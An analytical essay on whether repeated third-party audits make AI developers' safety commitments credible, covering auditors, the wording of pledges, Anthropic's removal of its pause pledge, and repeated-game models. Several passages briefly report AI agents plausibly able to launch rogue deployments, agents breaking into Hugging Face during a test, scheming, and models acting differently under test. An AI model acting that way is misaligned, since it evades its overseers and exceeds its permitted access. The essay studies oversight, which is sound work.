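# Repeated third-party audits and the credibility of AI developers' safety commitments

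## What is promised, who checks it, and what must hold for the check to count

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publicly promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft, and sometimes to delay or withhold a release. Outsiders see little of the work behind these promises. The tests run on private computers, and developers keep much of the detail secret, often for good reasons, since it could help a criminal or a competitor. As a result, customers, investors and governments mostly have to take the developer's word.

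That is bad for careful developers as well as for the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a responsible company pays for its safeguards while a less cautious one can make similar claims for less money. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay for the better one, a problem economists call adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues proposed a remedy long used in accounting, in which an independent outsider examines the private information and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. It is much less settled whether this can work for AI safety, because the developer may gain from cutting corners and often chooses, pays or grants access to the outsider who is supposed to catch it doing so.

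### Promises and the ways of checking them

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, restrict or delay its AI systems. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this pledge at length and then attacks it.

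A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks trigger which safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework usually contains many commitments, some firm and some vague. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes a comparison of twelve such policies in its *Featured Research* list. The policies share elements such as capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment safeguards.

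An audit is a check of a claim or practice against a stated standard, using non-public information. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an audit of one section of an Anthropic risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR read additional private material and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

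"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it, whether or not a promise is at stake. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio is doing an evaluation when it measures what a new model can do in biology. The same work becomes part of an audit when somebody uses the result to check a developer's claim, such as a claim that the model falls below a threshold in the developer's framework.

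Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system or safeguard to find out how it fails. A METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence) and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is less conclusive, because a better attacker or more time might have uncovered something.

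Certification is a public pass or grade based on an audit. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, compared it to independent laboratories testing a vacuum cleaner's battery against safety standards so that buyers don't have to (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). A certificate is easier to use than an audit report because it leaves out the reservations, but leaving them out is also dangerous. Certification also requires an agreed standard, and AI has hardly any. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said their field has no standards for how they work with developers or what goes into their reports.

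### The main auditors

Developers tend to call these outside bodies evaluators or assessors, but any that checks a developer's claims or practices is doing an auditor's job.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the organization mentioned most often. It studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free computing credit from them. METR also prototyped the idea behind many safety frameworks, that safeguards should grow with measured capability, so it now audits promises of a kind it helped to design.

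Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies how models behave, investigates incidents and builds open tools for both. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on biological risks. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Under a partnership from September 2026, its staff are to red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which is one of several subjects of dispute over money and independence in this small field.

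Two of the main bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to governments. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. This is some of the better evidence that outside testing changes what a company ships. But these developers were willing to fix the faults, so it is little evidence of how a developer with something to hide would behave.

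### From pre-release tests to embedded evaluators

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that AI companies had adopted plenty of ethical principles but outsiders could not tell whether anyone followed them. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test with evidence and argument. They observed that air passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. Their first recommendation, made before most of today's auditors existed, was a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits of AI.

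The first assessments were narrower. METR's list begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, and nearly everything on it for the next two and a half years concerns a particular model, such as GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4.5. Much of this work happened around a model's release, and some of it took only days. The public learned much more from it about what the models could do than about whether their developers were keeping promises.

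In October 2025, METR's checks expanded to cover a developer's argument as well as its model, when METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model might undermine the work of the people using it. A month later METR (2025) set out a plan to assess the whole industry regularly, in partnership with the companies. It carried out the first assessment in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

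In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose well before any finished model existed. Apollo also wanted evaluators inside companies because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, and because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

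An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models.

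These assignments cover quite different things. Apollo is to test four claims about subversion, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage it. Transluce is to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. But none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Amodei's pledge in September had put that job first. Outside scrutiny of AI models can grow quickly while the auditing of promises hardly grows at all.

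### The argument for repeated audits

The case for repeated audits as a source of credibility rests on six premises.

1. The promise is specific enough to be broken. A pledge to take safety seriously rules nothing out, so no auditor can document a breach of it. A pledge of employee-like access is better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made one too, and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* the lab could state flatly that its own access would not be comparable to an employee's.

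2. The auditor can find a breach. This takes skill, time and access, and time alone is often short. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release and got four. By a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

3. The auditor wants to report the breach. An auditor that depends on the developer for money, access or goodwill may soften what it finds, a failure known as auditor capture. METR itself has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of companies' products, give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

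4. The public can read the report. Developers commonly hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from what the auditor publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the auditor could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

5. A bad report costs the developer more than the breach gains. What it stands to lose is mainly its trust premium: the sales, investment, staff and regulatory freedom that come to a company because others believe it is safe. After the critical review of May 2026, METR expected Anthropic to revise its risk report. As penalties go that is a light one, and a breach that saved a company months of delay would easily be worth it.

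6. Repetition turns single results into a reputation. One clean audit may be luck, or a developer on its best behaviour for a fortnight. A long record is harder to fake and more painful to lose, provided that the rounds are comparable and that somebody keeps count. Between October 2025 and November 2026 METR published four assessments of Anthropic's risks, two about sabotage and two about the automation of research. That makes two observations on each question, a thin basis for a reputation.

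The premises about finding, reporting and publishing together determine the detection probability, p, which is the chance that, in one round, an auditor finds a breach, reports it and gets the report to the public. Suppose that an auditor finds four in five breaches and reports four in five of those, and that four in five of its reports reach the public with the finding intact. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so a developer that breaks its promise has almost an even chance of escaping detection in that round. The public penalty would have to be about twice the gain from the breach to deter cheating in a single round. If any one of the steps fails completely, p is zero, however reliable the other two are.

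Even if all six premises hold, a clean audit supports only the claim that the developer ran the test it had promised or kept the safeguard it had described. It does not prove that the system is safe, because a developer can fully keep a weak promise and still release something dangerous. Conversely, an auditor can fault the evidence and still accept the conclusion, as METR did in its review of May 2026. Brundage and colleagues add that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

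The state of evaluation science also limits what an audit can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to generalize beyond the test settings. Conrad Stosz of Transluce agreed that it is hard to call current evaluations sufficient, but he still counted their results among the best evidence the industry has. An auditor can establish quite firmly that a company did the safety work it promised, but be much less sure that this work covered the danger.

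Observers hold roughly three views on whether the argument succeeds. Anthropic is hopeful about voluntary audits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their reasoned conclusions. Gyges thinks an audit that depends on the developer's consent cannot be a real check, and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Others emphasize the design of the audit system and the law. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies will keep dictating terms until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. METR's review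 of May 2026 counts against the strongest form of Gyges's claim, since METR published an unwelcome finding even though it works by consent. But the finding was mild and concerned an argument whose conclusion METR shared. It is harder to say what an auditor in that position would do with a finding that could stop a major release.

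## Which safety commitments can be checked

Many safety commitments are too vague to break, and others bind the developer only as long as it wants to keep them. Two ideas from economics help separate these from credible ones.

### Cheap talk and credible commitment

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey. In their model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver, who then has to act. In the best-known version, the fact is a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to t. The sender would prefer t + b, where b is the sender's bias, and each side loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal.

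Let t be how safe a model really is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let b be how much more public trust the developer wants than the model deserves. When b is above zero, the developer can't credibly report t as an exact figure, because if people believed the figure, the developer would inflate it. A coarser message can still be informative. With b = 0.1, the most informative outcome has two messages, roughly "less safe" for t below 0.3 and "safe" for t from 0.3 to 1. People who hear "less safe" set their trust at 0.15 and people who hear "safe" set it at 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer exactly at the border would like trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer's messages convey no information about t.

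This fits the vagueness of many safety statements, although cautious lawyers and real scientific uncertainty would produce vagueness too.

A developer's promise about its future conduct gives others little reason to believe it if the developer can break it without penalty. A promise is credible when others can see that the developer will have reason to keep it when the time comes. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. The seller believes the buyer's limit because the seller can see the bet, the buyer can't cancel it, and the buyer would lose his stake by paying more. AI developers have made many public promises, but they have nearly always kept the power to withdraw them.

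### Five parts of an auditable promise

An auditor can check a commitment if it specifies an action, a trigger, a deadline, something observable and a rule for changing it. Suppose a developer promised that if a model scored above 60% on a biology test, it would withhold the model until an outside team had spent 20 working days attacking the safeguards. It also promised to publish the team's report within 30 days and to announce any weakening of these commitments six months before it took effect. An auditor could check every part of this. Without the test score, the developer could decide when the duty began, and without the 30-day deadline, the report would never be late. If the developer could waive the six months' notice, it could abandon the other commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

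(Not every promise needs a trigger. A promise to do something regardless of circumstances is simpler to audit than a conditional one.)

A short phrase can greatly weaken a commitment. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which seven companies agreed to in July 2023, describes security testing before release that independent experts would carry out "in part". Almost any amount of outside testing satisfies that. The original text also covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This was a better threshold, and it shows that revisions can also strengthen commitments.

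### The promises of 2024 and 2026

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and anyone could check whether they had. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This promise is more important, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input where it sees fit. Under the commitments, a company that changes its approach should say so publicly and give its reasons, which means it can abandon nearly anything as long as it explains why.

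The Seoul commitments leave most of the specifics to the companies' safety frameworks, and the early frameworks were openly provisional. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework exploratory and expected it to change significantly. Anthropic's first policy was firmer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would temporarily pause training more powerful models if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This wording specifies an action and a condition for taking it, but it says the policy "implicitly" requires the pause, and only people inside the company could tell whether the condition had been met.

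Compliance with Amodei's access pledge of September 12, 2026, is much easier to observe. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, evaluators were to have permanent, employee-level access so that they could verify adherence to Anthropic's safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei wanted them to check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

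"Employee-level" access is a good standard because an evaluator can ask what an employee can open and then try to open the same things. "Permanent" also helps, since withdrawing access later would break the promise. But employees don't all have the same access, and the pledge as reported doesn't specify which level evaluators would get or what they may publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding were unsettled.

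Altman replied that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea, wrote "we will do the same", and said there would be more to share soon. Because he used Amodei's terms, his promise was fairly specific, but he gave no date. When OpenAI named its assessors in November, it presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. The assessors also had less access than an employee would.

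The choice of yardstick matters because the Accord asks for much less. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text, most of which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, asks each company for four layers of control:

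- robust internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
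- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and oversees repairs

The phrase "as intended" is the weak point because each company decides what it intends, so a modest control that works as designed would pass. The four clauses set no deadline and require no public report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method and leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but found that it left other governance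 questions unanswered. An auditor could confirm that a signatory had hired an outside evaluator and set up a board committee, but would have little ground for saying that the signatory had broken the Accord in any other way.

| Promise | Action | Trigger | Date | Observable | Rule for changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul 2024, publish a framework | Clear | Not needed | February 2025 | The document | Publish changes and reasons |
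| Seoul 2024, withhold a model that is too risky | Clear | Thresholds set by the company | None | Mostly internal | Publish changes and reasons |
| Anthropic 2023, pause training | Clear | Safeguards fall behind capability | When triggered | Internal | Company may revise |
| Amodei 2026, evaluator access | Fairly clear | Not needed | Permanent, no start date reported | Comparison with an employee's access | None reported |
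| Altman 2026, evaluator access | Copies Amodei's | Not needed | "Soon" | Comparison with an employee's access | None reported |
| Accord 2026, external auditor | Partly clear | Not needed | None | Existence of an auditor | Companies meet to update standards |

The last column is the weakest. None of the six promises makes it slow or expensive for the company to change its mind.

### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

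The most careful count of promises kept is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scores all 16 eventual signatories on each. A company got one point if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

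The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 got zero. The paper's summary gives an average of 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average could not exceed 20.8%. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34.4%), and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

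Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many earned those points because they had no models that generate either. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them.

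A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and there are good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. The scores measure only the compliance an outsider could confirm, which is less than the actual compliance. They also don't show that the promises changed anybody's behaviour. The first group of signatories averaged 69.0% and the second 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the public can learn something about a company from its signing, but the commitments may not restrain it much.

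The two scorers agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%, which may be the study's most useful figure for auditing. The paper calls this agreement substantial, but a little over half of the final scores were ones, so two people assigning ones and zeros at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. Ambiguous wording was a main cause of the disagreements. If two researchers with the same documents and a shared list of indicators differ on one case in four, a developer will find it easy to dispute an auditor's finding of a breach.

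Wang and colleagues concluded that commitments should be specific, fit the company making them and allow public verification, for example through a report six months later on what the company did about each one. The Accord of 2026 took up some of this by including an outside check, whereas the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies carried them out. But the results of that check go to a committee of the company's own board, so anyone repeating the study on the Accord would still have to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

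### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank. The policy had force because the company pledged to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. A later revision made the policy more flexible but kept this pledge. In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

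Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement that the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic also gave three reasons why the policy could not continue unchanged.

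The thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Instead, politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

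The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification for the changes. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a high threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

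Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with two sets of measures, those Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade itself on. Version 3.0 requires Risk Reports every three to six months, and in certain circumstances outside experts without major conflicts of interest must review them. In February, no current model required that review, but Anthropic was already running pilots.

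Some of this gives auditors better material than what it replaced. They can check whether a report due every six months is on time, and a reviewer can show that its argument is bad, as METR did in May. One of the roadmap's goals is a central record of all critical AI development work, which an evaluator could inspect. But the goals are nonbinding, so missing one breaks no promise. Version 3.0 gave auditors more to check but removed the policy's largest promise.

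Critics replied that it had still been a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi listed the commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those abandoned. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, defended them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post under his own name. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was irrevocably binding itself.

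The LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* focused on that impression. One commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that if the company could change the commitment at any time, it had never committed to pausing, because it would pause only if its leaders thought that was a good idea. Another commenter wrote that people had expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the removal of the if-then structure, and that some had relied on that structure when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes in such a new kind of policy, that his earlier writing had recommended escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

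Karnofsky has the stronger argument about the literal text, but the critics have a stronger case about what a reasonable reader would have believed. Their case rests partly on private conversations, which nobody can verify, but Anthropic also presented the commitment without any condition about competitors when it announced the earlier revision. If the escape clause was the justification, one would expect evidence that its condition had been met. In its February announcement, however, Anthropic named no competitor that had failed to adopt comparable commitments, and it counted the spread of similar frameworks among the old policy's successes.

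### Passing every audit by rewriting the standard

Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. An auditor might have found full compliance both on February 23, under the old version, and on February 25, under the new one, even though Anthropic had in the meantime dropped a promise that many people relied on.

Even a perfect auditor can't stop a developer from rewriting a promise, because a rewrite leaves no breach to detect. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a developer $100 million in delay, and that a publicly exposed breach would cost it $300 million. With the detection probability of about 0.51 from the earlier example, the expected penalty for cheating is about $153 million, which is more than the cost of keeping the promise. But if rewriting the promise costs only $20 million in bad press and disappointed staff, the developer will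 rewrite it. A promise can make a developer bear a cost only up to the expected penalty for breaking it or the cost of changing it, whichever is smaller. These figures are invented, but the cost of a rewrite may well be low, since few people keep track of revisions. In September 2026, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* still described Anthropic's policy as a set of safeguards that the company "must" introduce at specified thresholds.

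A developer that left parts of its commitment undefined can get the same result without deleting anything, by later filling them in with requirements that are easy to meet. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have done this with ASL-4 and ASL-5, and said it rejected the option because it would undermine the policy's intent. That counts in its favour, because critics can object to an open retreat, whereas an auditor checking against a lenient definition of ASL-4 would have reported compliance.

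In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written more than a year before version 3.0, Karnofsky (2024) makes the best case against developers keeping their rules fixed. Nuclear regulators assess a limited set of risks, those that could damage the reactor core. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and some concern future systems that nobody can study yet. AI risk management could take decades to mature, so he wants companies to treat their commitments like early products, releasing something imperfect, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. On this view, critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

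He is right that the content has to change. Anthropic's trouble with biological thresholds is just what he predicted, and a company that stuck to a useless test for the sake of its reputation would make nobody safer. But the comparison with products is incomplete, because customers soon notice when an update makes a product worse and can go elsewhere, while the public may not find out that a safeguard has become weaker until something terrible happens. Counting revisions doesn't solve this, because a company that keeps weakening its commitments revises them as often as one that is learning. Somebody has to record whether each change makes the commitments stricter or weaker.

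GovAI's point about perverse incentives is also a serious objection to strict rules, since a developer that measures its own models can avoid a burdensome requirement by not finding that a model has reached the threshold that triggers it. One solution is to remove the requirement. Another is to let an outside auditor decide whether the model has reached the threshold, which preserves the commitment but requires far more trust in the auditor.

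A rule for revising safety commitments would preserve their credibility if it let a developer act on what it learned but not escape a duty that was about to take effect. The developer could strengthen a safeguard immediately, but could weaken one only after a notice period longer than the gap between audits, and any model already in training would stay under the old rule. With reports every three to six months, a little over six months' notice would guarantee at least one more report under the old wording. During the notice period, the auditor would report on compliance with both versions, so that readers could see whether the developer was abandoning a promise it was about to break. If Anthropic's policy had contained such a rule, the pledge to pause would have remained in force until about the end of August 2026.

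Two exceptions seem reasonable. A developer should be able to replace a useless safeguard immediately if the auditor agrees that the new one protects at least as well. It could also keep an escape clause for dealing with a reckless competitor, provided that "reckless" is defined in advance and someone outside the company confirms that the condition has been met. Karnofsky suggests a clause much like this, which would apply when a developer that hasn't made the commitments is close to building more capable models, though "close" would need a definition.

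A company can also repeal its revision rule, so the notice period should apply to changes in the notice period itself, and someone other than the chief executive should hold the power to waive it. The independent board committees that the Accord calls for could hold that power, or a developer could write the rule into its contract with the auditor. Either would make revisions slower and more public, but the developer chooses its auditor and can drop it, and a board committee still answers to the company's interests. The buyer in Schelling's example had a stronger commitment because the person he bet with wanted to collect if he broke it.

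## When keeping a promise pays under repeated audits

Suppose a developer has made a clear promise and can't rewrite it. Whether it keeps the promise depends on what it would give up by doing so, the chance that an audit would expose a breach, and what it would lose if exposed. Economists study such choices with repeated games, in which the same parties meet round after round and can reward or punish each other for what happened earlier.

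### The basic game

Time passes in rounds, each ending with an audit. In each round, the developer either pays c to keep its promise or breaks it and pays nothing. The developer earns the trust premium, R, in every round that the public trusts it, even if it is secretly breaking its promise. A breach becomes public with probability p. If that happens, the public never trusts the developer again, and the developer earns no further premium. The developer values income one round from now at δ (delta) times the same income today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. A patient developer has a δ close to 1.

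A developer that always keeps its promise earns R − c in every round. The total value of these earnings is V = (R − c) + δ(R − c) + δ²(R − c) + … = (R − c)/(1 − δ).

Now suppose the developer considers breaking its promise once. It gains c immediately, and with probability p it loses V from the next round on, so its expected loss is δpV. Keeping the promise pays if δpV is at least c. Substituting for V and rearranging gives the repeated-audit condition:

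R ≥ c × [1 + (1 − δ)/(δp)]

(Cheating in every round pays under exactly the same circumstances as cheating once, so there is no need for a separate condition.)

The 1 in the brackets covers the cost of keeping the promise. The fraction is an extra margin, without which the developer would gain more by cheating than it would lose in future rewards. Let c be 1. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, R must be at least 1.22. If audits are weaker and p falls to 0.1, R must be at least 2.11. If the developer is also less patient, with δ = 0.5, R must be at least 11. For a promise that costs $100 million a round, these minimums are $122 million, $211 million and $1.1 billion.

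More frequent audits help because they bring the penalty sooner. If δ = 0.9 for a whole year and each audit catches a breach with probability p = 0.1, R must be 2.11 times c with one audit a year, but only 1.27 times c with four. If the auditor instead spreads the same effort over four visits, so that p falls to 0.025 for each, R must be 2.07 times c, and almost all of the advantage disappears.

Meeting the condition makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. The public won't pay a premium if it expects the developer to cheat regardless, so the developer has no reason to behave better than expected. In the model in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016), firms can invest in quality, and never investing is likewise always a possible outcome.

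### Where the condition comes from

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would deliver the quality it had promised if no court could make it do so. The customers in their model can't judge quality before they buy, but they tell each other everything afterwards, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. That threat doesn't stop a firm from cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production, because future sales then bring no profit worth protecting. The firm stays honest only if customers pay enough above cost that the profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler compared the extra payment to "protection money".

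A price war between AI developers would therefore give them less reason to keep their promises, even if every auditor did excellent work, because they would have less profit to lose. Klein and Leffler also showed that an investment can serve as collateral if the firm can't recover its value after losing its customers. An expensive brand name is better collateral than a data centre that the developer could lease to a rival.

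The condition also appears in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980). If buyers notice a product's true quality with probability p, the price has to rise by 1 + r/p for each extra unit spent on quality, where r is the interest rate per period. Since r equals (1 − δ)/δ, 1 + r/p is the bracketed term in the condition above. The premium also repays a firm for building its reputation, as Shapiro stressed in the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A new firm has to sell good products at a low price until buyers trust their quality. If buyers paid the full premium to anyone who promised quality, "fly-by-night" firms would collect it, cheat and leave. By the same logic, a new AI developer shouldn't earn full trust just by signing a list of commitments.

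Shapiro also found that a higher legal minimum reduces the premium, because a cheating firm can't save as much. If a properly enforced law already required half of what a developer had promised, c would be half as large, and so would the R needed to keep the developer honest.

In Becker's (1974) more general account of deterrence, *Crime and Punishment*, people break the law if they expect to do better that way than with the alternatives, so deterrence depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, and a state could save on police by catching fewer people and punishing them harder. Offenders respond more to the probability if they like risk and more to the punishment if they dislike it.

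A larger loss of reputation can make up for a low chance of detection only up to a point, because a developer can't lose more trust than it has. With c = 1, R = 2 and δ = 0.9, the developer's future premium, net of the cost of keeping its promise, is worth 10 if it starts today and 9 if it starts next round. Audits must expose at least one breach in nine to deter cheating. If they expose fewer, even the permanent loss of all trust won't be enough without an additional penalty from a court or a contract.

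Klein and Leffler assumed that managers want wealth and place no value on honesty. That assumption is too pessimistic for AI developers, where many people care about safety for its own sake. Their presence makes a breach more unpleasant to commit and harder to hide. But the credibility of a commitment can't depend on them alone, because outsiders would then have to trust the developer's staff instead of its incentives.

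### How a weak link limits p

Because p multiplies the chances of finding, reporting and publishing a breach, it can't be larger than the smallest of the three.

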